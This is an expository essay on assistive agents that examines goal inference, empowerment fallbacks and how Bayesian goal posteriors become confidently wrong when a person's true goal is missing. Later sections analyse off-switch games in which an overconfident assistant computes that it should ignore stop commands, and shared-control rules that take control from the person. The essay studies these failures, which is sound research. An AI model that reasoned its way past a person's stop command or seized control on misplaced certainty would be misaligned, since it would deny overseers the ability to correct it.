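# Detecting when an assistant is confidently wrong about a person's goal, and falling back on empowerment

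## Goal inference, empowerment and switching between them

An assistive agent is a program or robot that acts alongside a person to make the person's task easier. It may work in the same room, clearing objects out of the way, or share the controls of a single machine with the person, which roboticists call shared autonomy. It usually has to act without knowing what the person is trying to do. Most designs use goal inference, in which the assistant estimates the person's goal from their actions and helps with that goal. The alternative is goal-agnostic assistance, which does not depend on knowing the goal. One version tries to increase the person's empowerment, which is roughly the number of different futures the person can bring about. A designer can also combine the two, using goal inference normally and falling back on empowerment when inference goes wrong. The assistant then needs a way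 to detect that inference has gone wrong, which is hard when the person wants something the designer never listed.

### A block on the goal

In *AvE* (Assistance via Empowerment), Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) compared the two kinds of help in a small simulation. A simulated person moves greedily across a grid towards a goal square. Blocks stand in the way, and only the assistant can move them, each time into an adjacent open square. The assistant is given the positions of the person and the blocks but not the goal. In one scenario the person starts in the centre of the grid with a block on each of the four sides. In the other the person starts in a corner, where two blocks are enough to close off every exit. The researchers ran 100 trials with randomly placed goals and counted a trial as a failure if the person did not reach the goal within 1,000 steps.

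The goal-inference assistant works from a goal set, a list of candidate goals. Du and colleagues tested it with a small set of two squares, which either included the true goal or left it out, and with a large set of every possible square. The empowerment assistant had no goal set. For comparison, they added an oracle, an assistant that is given the true goal.

| Assistant | Centre: success | Centre: mean steps | Corner: success | Corner: mean steps |
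|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal inference, two goals, true goal listed | 100% | 2.57 | 100% | 4.35 |
| Goal inference, two goals, true goal missing | 55% | 3.3 | 92% | 4.51 |
| Goal inference, every square listed | 50% | 2.27 | 90% | 4.35 |
| Empowerment | 100% | 4.8 | 100% | 5.24 |
| Empowerment, cheaper approximation | 100% | 6.71 | 99% | 8.79 |
| Oracle | 100% | 1.91 | 100% | 4.1 |

When the list is short and correct, goal inference is the better method. It always succeeds, and in the centre scenario it gets the person to the goal in 2.57 steps on average, compared with 4.8 for empowerment. When the list is wrong or very long, goal inference fails in about half of the centre trials, while empowerment never fails.

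The mean step counts leave out failed trials, which is why the assistant with every square on its list appears faster than the one with a short correct list. If each failure counted as the full 1,000 steps, the mean for the missing-goal case would be about 452. The difference between 50% and 55% is too small to interpret, since the sampling error on 100 trials is around five percentage points.

The failed trials all went wrong in much the same way. The assistant, mistaken or unsure about the goal, moved a block onto the true goal square, and the person walked up to the block and waited. Waiting gives the assistant no new evidence about the goal, which is also a problem for detection, so nothing changed before the trial ran out of time. An assistant can make this mistake if its list of possible goals omits the true goal square, because it then calculates that a block there would not hinder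 the person.

The table shows two failures with different causes. When the list contains every square, it always includes the true goal, but the assistant has too many candidates to tell apart. When the list contains only two wrong squares, the assistant's model of the person is misspecified, meaning that it cannot represent what the person wants. The success rates are almost the same, but a remedy for one failure may not fix the other.

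The experiment is small, and a simple program plays the person. Empowerment's perfect score also depends on the small number of blocks. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) reports a rerun of the task with 2, 5, 7 and 10 blocks. The 2020 method matched a newer empowerment method on the easiest version, but did worse than an assistant that moved at random on the harder ones, where the goal-inference baseline also failed. The newer paper describes the 2020 method as measuring the variance of final positions in random rollouts. That is the approximation in the table that needs less compute, so the result may be evidence against the approximation more than against empowerment itself.

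### How goal inference works

Du and colleagues describe their baseline in one sentence: the assistant keeps a probability for each candidate goal and updates it after each of the person's actions. One of the reviews that NeurIPS published for *AvE* (2020) contains the obvious question of how exactly it does this. (NeurIPS is the machine-learning conference where the paper appeared.) The standard answer is Bayes' rule, applied one action at a time:

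Pₜ(g) = P(aₜ | sₜ, g) Pₜ₋₁(g) / Σ P(aₜ | sₜ, g′) Pₜ₋₁(g′)

Here g is a goal, sₜ is the situation at time t, and aₜ is what the person did in it. The first factor in the numerator is the likelihood, the probability that someone with goal g would act this way. The second is the probability of g before the assistant saw this action. The denominator sums over every goal g′ in the goal set, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to one. The result is the goal posterior, which is the assistant's probabilities over the goal set after seeing the person act.

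To compute the likelihood, the assistant needs a model of how people pursue goals. The usual choice is the Boltzmann model, in which better actions are more probable but no action is impossible:

P(a | s, g) = exp(β Q(s, a, g)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′, g))

Q(s, a, g) scores how good action a is for reaching g, and the sum covers all the actions a′ open to the person. The rationality coefficient β measures how strongly the person's actions follow the assumed goal. At β = 0 the person acts at random, and as β grows they get closer to always taking the best action.

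To illustrate the two formulas, suppose the goal set contains two squares, A three steps to the east and B three steps to the west, each with probability 0.5. The person can move in four directions, and Q is minus the number of steps left after the move. If the person steps east, the model with β = 1 gives that step a probability of 0.71 if the goal is A and 0.10 if it is B, so the posterior for A rises to 0.88. After a second step east it is 0.98. With β = 0.1, the first step would raise the posterior only to 0.55, because a person who acts nearly at random reveals little about their goal. With β = 0, it would stay at 0.5.

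Researchers still use this method in much the same form. In *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms*, Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2026) describe BRACE, a shared-autonomy system in which the quality of an action depends mostly on the angle between the person's input and the direct line to the goal. They fitted β to 1,968 recorded cursor movements with known goals and got a value of 10. On 194 further movements, the inference picked the right goal 74.6% of the time after a quarter of the path and 98.7% after three quarters. Goal inference of this kind works well, even early in a movement, when the true goal is among the candidates.

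*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) lists several justifications for the Boltzmann model, including that it is the maximum-entropy distribution consistent with certain facts about observed behaviour. But it also argues that accurately inferring what people want requires richer models of bounded rationality. A low β can also mean that the model fits the person badly, however rational the person is, as in *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026), where the robot updates its estimates of β and the goal together. BRACE's β instead comes from the calibration data.

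### What empowerment measures

Empowerment is how much a person's actions can affect which future states they reach. The formal version borrows a quantity from communication theory, the channel capacity, which is the greatest amount of information that a channel can carry. The "channel" here is the world. The person puts in a sequence of actions A, and out comes a later state S′:

Empowerment(s) = max I(A; S′ | s)

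The term I is the mutual information, the number of bits one learns about the final state by being told the actions. The maximum is over all possible ways of choosing actions, so empowerment describes what the person could do from state s, whether or not they do it, and the formula doesn't include their goal.

If each action has exactly one outcome, the formula for empowerment reduces to the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinct states the person can reach, as Salge, Glackin and Polani derive in their survey *Empowerment* (2013). Their main illustration is a maze in which an agent can step in four directions or stay put, so one action can lead to at most five squares.

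Suppose the person is in the centre of the grid with those five actions, and only the person's own position counts as the state. With a block on every side, all five actions leave the person in the same square, so there is one reachable state, or log₂ 1 = 0 bits. If the assistant moves the northern block away, the person can stay or step north, which makes two states, or 1 bit. With all four sides open, there are five states, or 2.32 bits. In an open corner, there are at most three, or 1.58 bits.

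When the assistant looks two steps ahead, the person's empowerment depends on where the assistant puts the block. After the assistant's first move, the northern block stands on one of the three squares just beyond the gap. The person can then reach four squares in two steps (the starting square, the gap, and the two remaining squares beyond it), so their empowerment is 2 bits. If the assistant then pushes the block further away, the person can reach five. A block on any square within reach lowers the person's empowerment, which is why the empowerment assistant tends to keep blocks off the goal even though it doesn't know where the goal is.

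Only distinct outcomes count, so opening more options does not always help. Du and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that controls four doors. Opening door A adds no new outcome because the person does not fit through it, and opening door D adds none because it leads to the same place as door C.

In their gridworld they estimated empowerment by sampling 1,000 trajectories and taking the logarithm of the number of distinct final arrangements of person and blocks. The designer has to choose the horizon, which is the number of steps to look ahead. In Salge, Glackin and Polani's maze, a five-step horizon gives values between 3.46 and 5.52 bits, or between 11 and 46 reachable squares, which is enough contrast to tell open ground from a dead end. If the horizon is so long that every square is reachable from every other, all positions score the same and the measure gives no guidance. When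 actions have random outcomes, counting no longer works and one has to compute the channel capacity itself, usually with the iterative Blahut–Arimoto algorithm.

*The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes potential empowerment, the maximum defined above, from effective empowerment, the influence that a particular way of behaving actually exerts. Hikers on a summit with many trails down have high potential empowerment, which they exercise by setting off along different trails. The 2024 rerun of the gridworld used effective empowerment. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) also used it in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, where they trained a coding assistant to write the predictable parts of a program and stop where the programmer has a real choice to make. In their study, 18 participants preferred this assistant to a baseline 78% of the time.

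Ji and colleagues partly explain why empowerment should help someone whose goal is unknown. They prove that in worlds with a finite number of states, and with tasks drawn evenly from all directions, the potential empowerment of a state sets a lower bound on how well an agent there can adapt to a task it learns about later. They also prove that this bound fails in continuous worlds, where a state can have unlimited empowerment and be of almost no use for the task, and that it can fail when some kinds of task are much likelier than others. The gridworld of 2020, with its separate squares and randomly placed goals, is close to the case where the bound holds.

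### Switching on uncertainty

Du and colleagues saw that goal inference and empowerment fail in different situations. They remarked that switching to empowerment would easily resolve the failures of goal inference in their gridworld. In those failures, the person is standing next to a block that covers the goal, and removing the block increases the person's options more than any other move. They left combining the two methods to future work and gave no rule for when to switch. Their general formula is a fixed mixture that adds the person's empowerment, multiplied by a constant, to any other reward the assistant has. The constant does not change when the assistant's estimate of the goal gets better or worse.

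The simplest rule has the assistant update the goal posterior after each action and check how concentrated it is. If most of the probability sits on one goal, the assistant helps with that goal. If the probability is spread over several, it chooses the action that most increases the person's empowerment. The reasoning behind this uncertainty gate is sound as far as it goes. *MindZero* (2026) includes a task where a helper must work out which two blocks a builder wants to join. It notes that a helper that identifies the goal late is of little use, while one that commits early to a wrong goal can incur large penalties as it pursues that goal and then has to revise. The gate gives the assistant something useful to do while it is still uncertain.

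The most direct measure of concentration is the probability of the most likely goal. Another is the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely goals, which is how *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field* (2026) defines confidence. A third is entropy, −Σ P(g) log₂ P(g), which is zero when one goal has all the probability and largest when all goals are equally likely. In the example with squares A and B, entropy falls from 1 bit at the start to 0.14 bits after two steps east.

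Systems published this year rely on the same signal, but their cautious mode is not empowerment. *Uncertainty as a Planning Signal* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a conversational recommender that mostly asks questions until entropy is below half its maximum and the top candidate has a probability of at least 0.8, then commits to an item. BRACE makes the change gradually. It blends the robot's command with the person's, and increases the weight on the robot's command from about 0.28 when the goal is unclear to about 0.74 as the posterior sharpens. In a cursor task with 12 participants, success rose from 72.1% without assistance to 98.3% with BRACE.

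All of these measures share a defect that is serious for a fallback. They measure uncertainty about which listed goal is right, but not about whether the right goal is on the list. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) identifies this as the reason methods that carefully track uncertainty still fail when the true objective is absent. In the example with squares A and B, suppose the person is walking to a third square, five steps to the east, which the goal set does not contain. The first two steps are the same, so the posterior for A is still 0.98 and the entropy is still 0.14 bits. The recommender's thresholds would both be met, and the assistant would start helping with A.

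The evaluations of these systems could not have exposed the problem. Ling and colleagues tested theirs on lists of 300 candidates that always included the item the user really wanted, along with 299 distractors. BRACE's mathematics also assumes that the true goal is among the candidates. Farhadi and colleagues prove that the robot's best share of control rises as uncertainty falls, but the detailed proof models falling uncertainty as probability moving onto the true goal. If the probability moves onto a wrong goal instead, the proof does not apply, and giving the robot more control may well be the worst response. Their discussion of limitations covers the quality of the robot's expert policy and the need to adapt to individual users, but not the possibility that the true goal is missing from the candidates.

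One remedy is to add an answer for cases where none of the listed options fits, which a plain uncertainty gate lacks. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) describes a robot system that instructs a language model to choose "an option not listed here" if none of the listed behaviours fully meets the user's intent. How well this works depends on the model's judgement of what counts as a full match.

In the gridworld, the gate would probably fix the failure that occurs when every square is listed as a possible goal, but not the one that occurs when the list contains only two wrong squares. Every listed goal is equally likely at the start of a trial, so the assistant would begin with empowerment and open a way out for the person. With every square listed, the posterior would tend to stay spread out, and the assistant would keep increasing the person's options while it did. With only two wrong squares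 listed, a few steps toward one of them could be enough to concentrate the posterior. The assistant would then return to goal inference and could again put a block on the square the person is trying to reach.

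## Why a wrong goal can look certain

In the example with the third square, the missing goal lay directly behind A, so the person's first steps could not have revealed the mistake. But even when the person does things that no listed goal explains, the goal posterior often concentrates on one goal. Bayes' rule compares the listed goals only with one another, so a goal that explains the person's actions badly can still get nearly all the probability if the others explain them worse.

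### A person walking north

Suppose a person can step north, east, south or west. The goal set contains A, far to the east, and B, far to the west, and the assistant starts with a probability of 0.5 for each. A step towards a goal has a utility of 1, a step away from it has a utility of −1, and a step north or south has a utility of 0. These utilities take the place of Q in the Boltzmann model, with β = 2. The person's real goal, which is not in the goal set, lies mostly north and slightly east. The person walks north, north, north, east, and repeats this pattern.

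| | If the goal is A | If the goal is B | Random moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a step north | 0.105 | 0.105 | 0.25 |
| Probability of a step east | 0.776 | 0.014 | 0.25 |
| Probability of a step south | 0.105 | 0.105 | 0.25 |
| Probability of a step west | 0.014 | 0.776 | 0.25 |
| Likelihood of all eight moves | 8.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ |

The eight moves are six steps north and two steps east. They are about 2,981 times as likely under A as under B, so the posterior for A is 99.97%. But they are also about 19 times as likely under a model of someone who moves at random as they are under A. The assistant is therefore predicting the person's steps worse than chance, when it should predict them better than chance if it had found their goal.

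The steps north are strong evidence that something is wrong, but they have no effect on the posterior. They multiply the likelihoods of A and B by the same factor, about one in 750,000, which cancels when the assistant divides by the total. The posterior therefore depends only on the two steps east. It is still 50% after the first three moves, and the first step east raises it to 98.2%. Watching for longer makes the assistant more certain while the fit gets worse. After 16 moves, the posterior for A is 99.99999%, but the random model fits the moves better by a factor of about 358.

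The measures that an uncertainty gate could use all wrongly indicate that the assistant has identified the goal. After eight moves, the entropy is 0.004 bits and the gap between the two goals' probabilities is 0.999. The evidence of poor fit is in the denominator of Bayes' rule, which the assistant computes at every step to rescale the probabilities and then discards. Over the eight moves, the denominators multiply to about 4.0 × 10⁻⁷, which is 38 times smaller than the likelihood of the same moves under random movement.

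### The least bad hypothesis wins

Statisticians often measure how far a model is from the truth by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a goal g in this example it is

D(g) = Σ P(a) log₂ [P(a) / P(a | g)]

where P(a) is how often the person really takes action a, and the sum covers all the actions. The divergence is zero if the model predicts those frequencies exactly, and it is large if the model gives a low probability to things that happen often. Here it is 1.72 bits for A, 3.16 bits for B and 1.19 bits for random movement. Each move adds, on average, the difference between the divergences of B and A, which is 1.44 bits, to the logarithm of the odds in favour of A. If both divergences were ten bits larger, the assistant would become certain of A just as quickly.

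The same thing happens beyond this example. *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (Berk, 1966) shows that even when the truth may lie outside the model, under certain conditions all of the posterior probability ends up inside a set that depends on the model, the prior and the real source of the data. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) gives a simpler version for a finite list of hypotheses. If every divergence is finite, a single hypothesis is closest to the truth, and each hypothesis starts with some probability, then the posterior for the closest one tends to 1 as independent observations accumulate. These conditions don't limit how far the closest hypothesis may be from the truth. The review calls the result a strong consistency guarantee, which is fair if the aim is to find the best model on the list, but the result is a hazard for an assistant that treats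 a high posterior as permission to act.

*Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) extends the result to much richer models, where the posterior again concentrates near the points with the smallest divergence. But Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013), in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, give examples in which the usual assumption about the prior does not ensure this. Most of these theorems also assume that observations are independent draws from one distribution, but a person's next step depends on where they are. For a real assistant, the theorems therefore describe a strong tendency rather than a guarantee.

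Berk also showed that the final set can contain more than one hypothesis, and that the posterior need not settle within it. This leaves one case where an uncertainty gate might still work. If the person's goal were due north and they only stepped north, A and B would explain every move equally badly, so the posterior would stay at 0.5 and the assistant would keep using its fallback.

A Bayesian method can become almost certain of one of two hypotheses even when both are equally wrong. Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, studied this problem because Bayesian methods for reconstructing evolutionary trees report near-certainty so often that biologists commonly print a probability only when it is below 100%. Their simplest example is a fair coin with two equally wrong hypotheses: that it lands heads 40% of the time, and that it does so 60% of the time. With 1,000 tosses,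 the posterior falls between 1% and 99% in only about 27% of datasets. With a million tosses, it does so in fewer than 1%. In the rest, the method gives almost all the probability to one of the two false hypotheses, chosen at random by how the tosses happened to fall.

The same happens to someone who walks north but sometimes drifts, say by stepping north 80% of the time, east 10% and west 10%. One extra step to either side makes the assistant 98.2% certain of the goal on that side. The person has taken equal numbers of steps east and west in only about 20% of walks after 20 moves, and in about 9% after 100. In all other walks, the assistant is at least 98% certain of A or B.

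When one hypothesis is closer to the truth, it eventually dominates, but this can take many observations. Yang and Zhu replaced the 40% hypothesis with one of 42%, which is slightly less wrong. With 1,000 tosses, the worse hypothesis still got a posterior above 99% in 14.8% of datasets, and the chance of this stayed above 1% for every number of tosses from 36 to 11,611. Yang and Zhu write that the method "becomes overconfident before it becomes reliable." An assistant usually observes tens of actions, so it may settle on a wrong goal even when another wrong goal is closer to the truth. The effect requires hypotheses that err in opposite directions, as A and B do. When Yang and Zhu compared 40% with 42%, which err in the same direction, the less wrong hypothesis dominated.

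A lower β makes the assistant slower to reach certainty. In the walk with three steps north for each step east, the natural logarithm of the odds for A grows by β/2 per move on average. With β = 0.1 instead of 2, the assistant would need 160 moves instead of eight to become 99.97% certain of A. A short task may end before then, but a fixed low β also makes the assistant slower to identify the right goal when that goal is on its list.

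### Giving the robot control

In shared autonomy, a high posterior can take the controls away from the person. Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021), in *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, showed how this happens with a simulated robot arm that had two known goals. They took a path that led as directly as possible to a third goal, which was not in the set, and compared three rules for sharing control along it. The belief-based rule sets the robot's share of control from the posterior P of the most likely goal:

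robot's share = (nP − 1) / (n − 1)

Here n is the number of goals in the set. The robot's share of control is 0 when all the goals are equally likely and 1 when the robot is certain. Neither known goal fit the path well, but one fit better than the other, so its posterior quickly went to 1. The rule would then have cut the person's share of control to zero.

One of the other two rules used the distance to the predicted goal, and the other used a confidence estimate that does not compare goals with one another. The confidence rule would have left the person in full control throughout. The distance rule does not depend on how high the posterior is, but it can fail when the person passes close to a known goal on the way to an unknown one. This happened in two of the study's tasks, and the robot took over and steered towards the known goal.

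The comparison covers a single path, and no person was there to react to the robot. It is still good evidence, because the result follows from how the posterior is normalised. Zurek and colleagues point out that any other rule that depends on the posterior would have the same problem once the posterior had gone to 1. They note an exception when a person happens to act in a way that is equally unlikely under every known goal.

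Designers still use such rules. In *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field*, from 2026, the gap in probability between the two most likely goals adjusts the blend of the person's and the robot's commands. With only two goals, this gap equals the robot's share in the belief-based rule, so it would be 0.999 in the example with the person walking north. The robot's command averages the commands for all the listed goals, weighted by the posterior. When the gap passes a threshold, the robot also switches from passively resisting movement to actively guiding it. Twelve people tested the system by grasping stationery from a desk. In some trials they changed their minds or wavered, but they always chose among the same three items, and the robot had a trained policy for each.

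BRACE, the 2026 system of Farhadi and colleagues, gives its controller the whole posterior over the listed goals instead of only the most likely goal. This helps when several listed goals are plausible, but it can't reveal that a goal is missing, because the probabilities of the listed goals add up to one whatever the person does. Farhadi and colleagues also calibrated the probabilities, adjusting them so that a goal given 90% probability is the correct one about 90% of the time. But they calibrated on movements with known goals, so the calibration doesn't establish how to interpret the probabilities when the person's goal isn't on the list.

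The controller depends heavily on the posterior. When Farhadi and colleagues replaced it with equal probabilities for all goals, the success rate fell by 7.4% and completion time rose by 26.9%.

### Why a certain assistant may ignore a stop command

A person can still tell a mistaken assistant to stop, but whether the assistant has any reason to obey depends partly on the same posterior. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a robot that tries to maximise a person's utility without knowing it exactly. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce the action and let the person decide whether to stop it. If the person always decides correctly, waiting for that decision is never worse than the other two options. It is strictly better if the robot gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad, because the robot then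 learns from the person's decision.

A simplified version shows how certainty weakens the robot's incentive to defer. Suppose the robot estimates that an action is worth 1 to the person with probability p and −1 otherwise, where p is above 0.5. If the robot waits, the person decides whether to allow the action, and makes the wrong decision with probability ε. A blocked action is worth 0. Acting at once has an expected value of p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. Waiting has an expected value of p(1 − ε) − (1 − p)ε, or p − ε. The robot should therefore defer only if 1 − p is greater than ε, which means its estimated chance of being wrong is higher than the person's chance of deciding wrongly.

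Suppose that, in the walk north, helping with A is worth 1 if A is the goal and −1 if B is. If the assistant also uses the Boltzmann model with β = 2 for the person's use of the stop button, it expects them to make the wrong choice about 12% of the time. It therefore has a reason to wait only while the posterior for A is below 88%. The first step east takes the posterior to 98.2%, so from then on the assistant calculates that it should go ahead without asking.

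If the person manages to give a stop command anyway, the assistant can treat it as one more observation and update on it with Bayes' rule. After eight moves, one such command would lower the posterior for A only from 99.97% to 99.75%. All of the lost probability would go to B, which is also wrong.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a more general formula for a robot whose estimate of the utility follows a bell curve. The robot's incentive to defer is a benefit that grows with the variance of the estimate, minus a loss that depends on the expected utility and on how often the person would overrule the robot. As the variance shrinks to zero, only the loss remains. They warn designers that an overconfident agent will be difficult to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective. *The Veto Variable* (2026) repeats the warning and notes that the incentive to defer also weakens if the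 agent can get the same information from another source.

A system is sometimes right to ignore a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where a big red off switch would be irresponsible. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) records a disagreement over whether disregarding some shutdown commands is a feature or a bug. The answer depends on whether the system's certainty is justified. The car's certainty about driving safely to school is justified and the assistant's certainty about A is not, but both make the same calculation.

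*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines what happens when the model contains an error. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the general framework behind the off-switch game. In Carey's game, a hidden parameter is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A risky action is worth 2 to the person if the parameter is 0 and −50 if it is 1, and a safe action is worth 1. With probability 0.1, a programming error flips a sign, so the system computes the risky action's value as +54 when the true value is −50.

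The faulty system takes the risky action regardless of the person's orders or what it has learned about the parameter. The error and the harmful case coincide 5% of the time, for an average loss of 2.5. Since the person can gain at most 2, the game isn't worth playing, however they give orders. A stop button doesn't help, because the faulty system calculates that stopping only loses value. If the designer hard-codes the system to obey the button, the person can expect to gain 0.9, but this protection also fails if the system can avoid the situations in which the button works.

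Carey's games show that uncertainty alone is not enough. The faulty system has the correct probabilities for the parameter, but it rates the risky action as good under both values, so learning the true value from the person would not change its choice. Carey built the games to make this point, so they don't show how common such errors are.

A missing goal can have the same effect. In the gridworld with two wrong squares on the list, a block on the person's true goal would be harmless if either listed square were the goal. An assistant that gave each listed square a posterior of exactly 50% would still have no reason to stop when the person objected to the block.

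### How far a larger goal set or a better prior helps

Starting the assistant with more goals helps only if one of the added goals is close to the person's true goal. In the example, if the assistant also considers a goal C far to the north, with equal prior probabilities, then after eight moves C has a probability of 99.97% and A has 0.03%. If the added goal is far to the south instead, A stays at 99.97%. A longer list is useful only because it is more likely to include a goal close to the true one.

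*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) reached a similar conclusion with simulated robots that infer preferences from a person's orders. The robots describe each action by features the person may care about. A robot whose model lacked some of the relevant features was less obedient than it should have been, and could do worse than one that followed every order. A robot with extra, irrelevant features was more obedient than necessary but still did better than one that followed every order. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend erring on the side of a more complex model.

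This is partly because such a robot can follow an order only if some set of preferences it considers possible would make the ordered action the best one. Stepping north is never the best move for A or B, so if those are the only goals on the list, an assistant that acts on the goal it rates most likely will not obey an order to go north. Adding C to the list makes it possible for the assistant to obey.

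With many goals on the list, the posterior is also more likely to stay spread out, as in the gridworld, and an uncertainty gate can detect that. Size is less of an obstacle than it was. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites AssistanceZero, a system that gave effective help in a Minecraft environment with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Language models can also propose goals that the designer did not think of. But even a set this large contains only goals that the designer's description of the world can express. Carey argues that a system kept safe by uncertainty alone would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and that Bayesian reasoning over so many possibilities is intractable. Carey prefers a small, verified shutdown module that works even when the rest of the model is wrong.

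Including the true goal matters much more than getting its prior right. If A started at 1% instead of 50%, with B taking the rest, the posterior for A would still be 96.8% after eight moves and 99.999% after 16. If the true goal is missing, its prior is zero, and no amount of evidence can raise it. But if C were included with a prior of only 1%, with A and B sharing the rest, its posterior would be 98.4% after eight moves.

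Making the assistant more uncertain in general does not reliably fix this either. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) finds that when the person and the AI see different things, giving the AI less information can make it defer less.

Another option is to add a hypothesis that the person's moves follow none of the listed goals. In the example, suppose random movement is added as a third hypothesis, with the same prior as A and B. After eight moves, random movement has a posterior of 95% and A has 5%. The assistant would then have a reason to stop helping with A, although it still would not know where the person was going.

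Milli and colleagues proposed a check with a similar purpose, which Carey describes as policy-mixing. The robot follows orders for a fixed number of steps while testing whether its model predicts those orders accurately. If the model fails the test, the robot defers to the person from then on. Carey objects that the model can pass for the wrong reason. If the robot's software treats a good action and a bad one as the same, it will predict the person's choices perfectly and then carry out the bad one. The entry for random movement has the same weakness. An assistant that recorded only movement to the east or west would miss the six steps north, and the two steps it did record would fit A very well.

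## Estimating the person's apparent rationality from their actions

In the Boltzmann model, β = 0 means the person moves at random. The assistant can estimate β from the person's actions instead of fixing it in advance. The estimate will tend to be high when the person is heading for a listed goal and low when no listed goal explains their actions.

Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, developed this method for robots that have to keep out of a walking person's way. They treat β, which researchers usually interpret as the person's rationality, as a measure of how well the robot's model currently explains the person. Someone who walks around a puddle is acting sensibly, but their steps look irrational to a robot that cannot see the puddle. Fisac and colleagues call the estimate of β model confidence, and Zurek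 and colleagues later called it situational confidence.

### Updating β after each action

The robot starts with a short list of possible values for β. Fisac and colleagues used about ten, spaced on a logarithmic scale, because updating over every possible value would be too slow in real time. For the person walking north, suppose the ten values are 0.05, 0.09, 0.16, 0.29, 0.53, 0.95, 1.7, 3.1, 5.6 and 10. With the two listed goals, A to the east and B to the west, there are 20 pairs of a β and a goal. The assistant starts by giving each pair a probability of 1/20, and after each action it applies Bayes' rule to the pairs:

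bₜ(β, g) = P(aₜ | sₜ, g, β) bₜ₋₁(β, g) / Σ P(aₜ | sₜ, g′, β′) bₜ₋₁(β′, g′)

Here b is the joint belief over β and the goal. The likelihood for each pair of β and goal is the Boltzmann formula with those values, and the sum covers all 20 pairs.

The person's steps north are strong evidence about β, although they had no effect on the goal posterior when β was fixed. Under either goal, the first step north has a probability of about 0.25 if β is 0.05 and about 0.00005 if β is 10, so it lowers the odds of β = 10 against β = 0.05 by a factor of about 5,500.

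After all eight moves, the four highest values of β have a combined probability of 1.4%, down from 40% at the start. Adding up the probabilities of the pairs that contain A gives A a probability of 72%, compared with 99.97% when β was fixed at 2.

Between actions, the robot smooths its belief so that old evidence fades. Fisac and colleagues do this by letting the probabilities slowly even out, since a model that fits now may stop fitting later. A common version mixes a little of the starting belief b₀ back in at every step:

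b ← (1 − r) b + r b₀

The designer sets the reset rate r to a small number. For example, suppose A is the only goal, β can only be 0.05 or 10, and the person takes six steps north and then walks directly east. Without smoothing, it would take 39 steps east before β = 10 became the more likely value again. With r = 0.05, it would take three. If the designer also smooths the belief about goals, the probability of a listed goal that the assistant had almost ruled out can recover in the same way, but this doesn't help with a goal missing from the list.

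A joint belief is practical when the unknown quantities have few possible values. Otherwise, the robot can estimate the other quantities separately and use its current estimates when it updates β, as Fisac and colleagues did with walking speed. They also suggest using a drop in β as a cue to re-estimate the rest of the model. An assistant with an empowerment fallback would use the same cue to stop relying on the goal posterior.

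### A low β for the person walking north

A simpler calculation finds the single value of β that best fits the moves. At this value, the average utility that the model predicts equals the average utility of the moves the person made. For goal A, only steps east (worth 1) and west (worth −1) count, so the predicted average is

P(east) − P(west) = (exp(β) − exp(−β)) / (exp(β) + 2 + exp(−β)) = tanh(β/2)

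The person takes one step east in every four, so the observed average is 0.25. Solving tanh(β/2) = 0.25 gives a β of about 0.51, far below the original setting of 2.

If the assistant uses this β for both goals, the two steps east favour A by a factor of 7.7 instead of 2,981, and the posterior for A falls from 99.97% to about 89%. The joint belief gave 72% because it also includes values of β below 0.51, which make the steps even less informative.

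The belief still favours A in both calculations, and it would strengthen with time. If the person repeats the pattern for 16 moves, the best-fitting β is still 0.51, but the posterior for A at that β is 98.3%. Even the joint belief, without smoothing, reaches 99.8% for A after 80 moves. Using an estimated β in an uncertainty gate would therefore delay the switch to goal-directed help but not prevent it. The low β is the useful signal, and the assistant has to check it separately from the goal posterior.

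### Tests with walking people

Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walking trajectories from 16 people in three environments. They replayed each recording while a simulated quadcopter flew to its own destination, avoiding any plan with a predicted collision probability above 1%. They compared a robot that inferred β with two that kept it fixed, at 0.05 and 10 respectively. They measured safety by the smallest distance between the person and the quadcopter, and efficiency by the quadcopter's travel time.

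In the first environment, people walked straight to a goal the robots knew about, and all three robots performed about equally well. In the second, people walked to the same goal but had to go around a coffee spill that was missing from the robots' model. The robot that inferred β almost always kept a safe distance and arrived sooner, while the other two came closer to the person.

The third environment most closely resembles the problem of a missing goal. People walked to two known goals and then back to their starting point, which was not on the robot's list of goals. All three robots were similarly safe, but the one that inferred β was several seconds faster than the other two. It could plan confidently while the person walked to the known goals and become cautious when the person walked back.

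In the second environment, β was low even though the robot had the right goal. An assistant that treated every low β as a sign of a missing goal would raise a false alarm at the coffee spill, declaring its goal set inadequate when the set contains the true goal. A robot avoiding collisions can give the person more room whatever the reason its predictions are failing. The reason for a low β matters more for an assistant that switches to an empowerment fallback, because switching loses the benefit of goal-directed help.

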